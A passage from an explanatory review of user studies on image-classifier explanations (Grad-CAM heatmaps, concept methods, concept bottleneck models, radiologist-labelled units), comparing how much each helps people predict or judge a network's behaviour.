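*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that this design is unfair to prototype methods because it separated the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, which the networks use. The design also used prototype explanations that were much simpler than the real ones, which may have made prototype methods look more useful than they are. Neither objection affects the Grad-CAM results.

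### Learning to predict the network

Another way to test whether people understand a network is to ask them to predict its output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 crowd workers, of whom 723 passed the screening. Each participant saw five photographs with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's output for seven new photographs without heatmaps, and repeated the whole process twice with other photographs. If the test had included heatmaps, people could have read the prediction off them without having learned anything about the network.

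The *utility* of an explanation method is

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}},$$

combined over the three sessions. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

The first task used a network that had learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had seen no heatmaps predicted its output correctly 62% of the time on average. Those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps did so 82% of the time, a utility of 1.34. In the second task, the network distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which is hard for non-botanists. The original gradient maps helped most in this task, raising accuracy from 75% to 85%.

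The third task was about a ResNet-50's failures. The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the photographs in the task. None of the six kinds of heatmap helped people significantly. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were 54% accurate, compared with 60% for people without heatmaps.

Colin and colleagues found no sign that unfaithful heatmaps explained the failure. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict which methods would help people, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. So the good deletion scores of *ConEx* and other methods are weak evidence that they will help anyone understand the network better.

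Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. On a husky photograph, a heatmap over the snow is enough to show that the network relied on the snow. But both kinds of fox have ears, so a heatmap over the ears doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour mattered. To support this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less where the regions were more alike. However, they compared only three tasks, which also differed in many other ways.

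If this explanation is right, concepts should help with the foxes. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. Its method starts from the same contributions as the ranked list of units. It adds them to the class scores one at a time, largest first, until the network's predicted class has the highest score, and explains the prediction with those units. In the ski-resort example, "snow" alone would be enough, since it gives "ski resort" 2.4 and "bedroom" −1.5. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the median number of units needed was also one. The method then blurs increasingly large parts of the photograph until the unit's activation falls below a threshold, and shows the blurred region. People work out what the unit detects by comparing these regions across photographs.

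They ran the same kind of prediction test with 465 participants, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. For the huskies and wolves and for the otters and beavers, their explanations were significantly more useful than those of two other concept methods, CRAFT and ACE (which groups similar image segments into concepts). For the foxes, the advantage wasn't significant, and people who had seen no explanation did at least as well as any other group.

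This counts against the idea that heatmaps failed on the foxes only because they don't show "what". But it isn't decisive, because people without explanations already predicted the network correctly 86% of the time here, compared with 60% in the earlier study, so there was much less left to learn. The explanations also had no written labels. Someone who sees a highlighted ear on several foxes may still not know what about the ears matters. With a correct label such as "large ears", they would know.

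### Concepts against heatmaps

The clearest direct comparison comes from the study that accompanied Concept Relevance Propagation. Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on photographs, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Crowd workers then saw explanations for photographs with such a border and had to decide whether it had influenced the prediction. Each of the five methods had its own group of 25 people. The concept explanations consisted of heatmaps for individual units along with example images in which those units had been relevant. These were the results for three of the methods, where guessing would give 50%:

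| Explanation | Border used, and participants noticed | Border not used, and participants said so |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People were significantly more accurate with the concept explanations than with any of the four kinds of heatmap. The second column shows that people with heatmaps often suspected that the border had influenced the prediction when it hadn't. When a heatmap highlights the edge of the photograph, the network might have used the border or an object next to it, and example images can show which.

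Participants were poor judges of how well they had done. Those shown integrated gradients were the most confident (about 77%) but performed worst, and those shown the concept explanations found them the least clear. A study that asked only which explanation people liked might have reached the opposite conclusion.

The task favoured concept explanations in one respect, because participants knew exactly which flaw to look for, and users of a real network rarely do. Colin and colleagues mention an earlier study on synthetic images in which people had to find the features that biased a network. People given concept explanations or edited versions of the images did no better than people given no explanation.

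Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, looked at whether concepts improve people's own decisions. They used concept bottleneck models, which derive their answers from predicted concepts. In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs, with a second opinion from a model that was right about seven. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate model, whose concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Some participants saw only the advice, and others also saw the concepts, sliders for changing them, and saliency maps.

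People who saw the concepts agreed with the model more often, but their decisions didn't become significantly more accurate. More agreement helps only if people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and Furby and colleagues found that people's trust in the model was sometimes misplaced. The blackjack players were divided into eight groups of about 13, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

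The sliders let a doctor who doubts a concept switch it off and see whether the diagnosis changes, a kind of test that the early error diagnoses lacked. Only 7 of the 12 experts used them, and only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had access to them. Furby and colleagues conclude that people need to interact with a model several times before they understand how it reaches its predictions, and that showing concepts with or without sliders had a similar effect on accuracy.

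Work on correcting a model, rather than a single decision, has been more encouraging. In two studies, researchers trained a model on images in which certain concepts occurred together and then changed the combinations. Participants looked at examples and chose which concepts the model should stop using. Removing those concepts improved the model more than removing random ones, and nearly as much as further training. Concepts are better suited to this than a heatmap for one photograph, which doesn't give people anything to switch off.

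Some studies test only the steps that come before such decisions. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people a photograph with one highlighted concept and asked them to find the matching concept among five candidates and describe it in a word or two. This tests whether people recognise the concept and agree on its name, which is necessary for a useful explanation, but it doesn't test whether they can predict what the network will do. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compared heatmaps, concepts and prototypes using mock-ups. Its concept version crossed out concepts that were missing from the photograph and marked the location of a concept when the user pointed at it. Mock-ups are a sensible way to study how to present explanations, but they can't show whether a real network's explanations are good enough to rely on.

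### Labels from radiologists

For the skin photographs, two dermatologists had chosen the concepts, using standard terms such as "plaque" and "scale". Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) showed in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* that specialists can also name the units of a network that has already been trained. Broden's everyday concepts are of little use for mammograms, so the team asked two breast radiologists and a medical physicist to describe what they saw, rather than matching units to existing masks.

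The researchers further trained four networks pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-152) on mammogram patches. The networks learned only whether a patch contained a cancerous lesion, not what kind of abnormality it showed. For each unit, the experts looked at the patches that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and described any phenomenon they recognised and its association with breast cancer.

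Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary that radiologists use for mammograms, and found considerable overlap. One Inception unit responded to masses with spiky edges, a VGG-16 unit to many calcifications, and an AlexNet unit to dense tissue with large calcifications. Other units had no clear connection with cancer, and some mixed masses with calcifications. One VGG-16 unit responded to the chest muscle, which matched none of the BI-RADS categories. If that unit ranked high in the explanation of a cancer prediction, a radiologist would have good reason to be suspicious, but someone without medical training might not notice the problem.

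The overlap with BI-RADS is somewhat less impressive than it sounds. The researchers chose the units partly because their top patches mostly showed cancer, which makes a match with a vocabulary for describing abnormalities more likely. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. They described what each unit responds to in general, but did not rank the units' contributions to the classification of any one mammogram. A study like those on birds and blackjack, using mammograms that the network misclassifies, could test whether such a ranking would help a radiologist catch the error.
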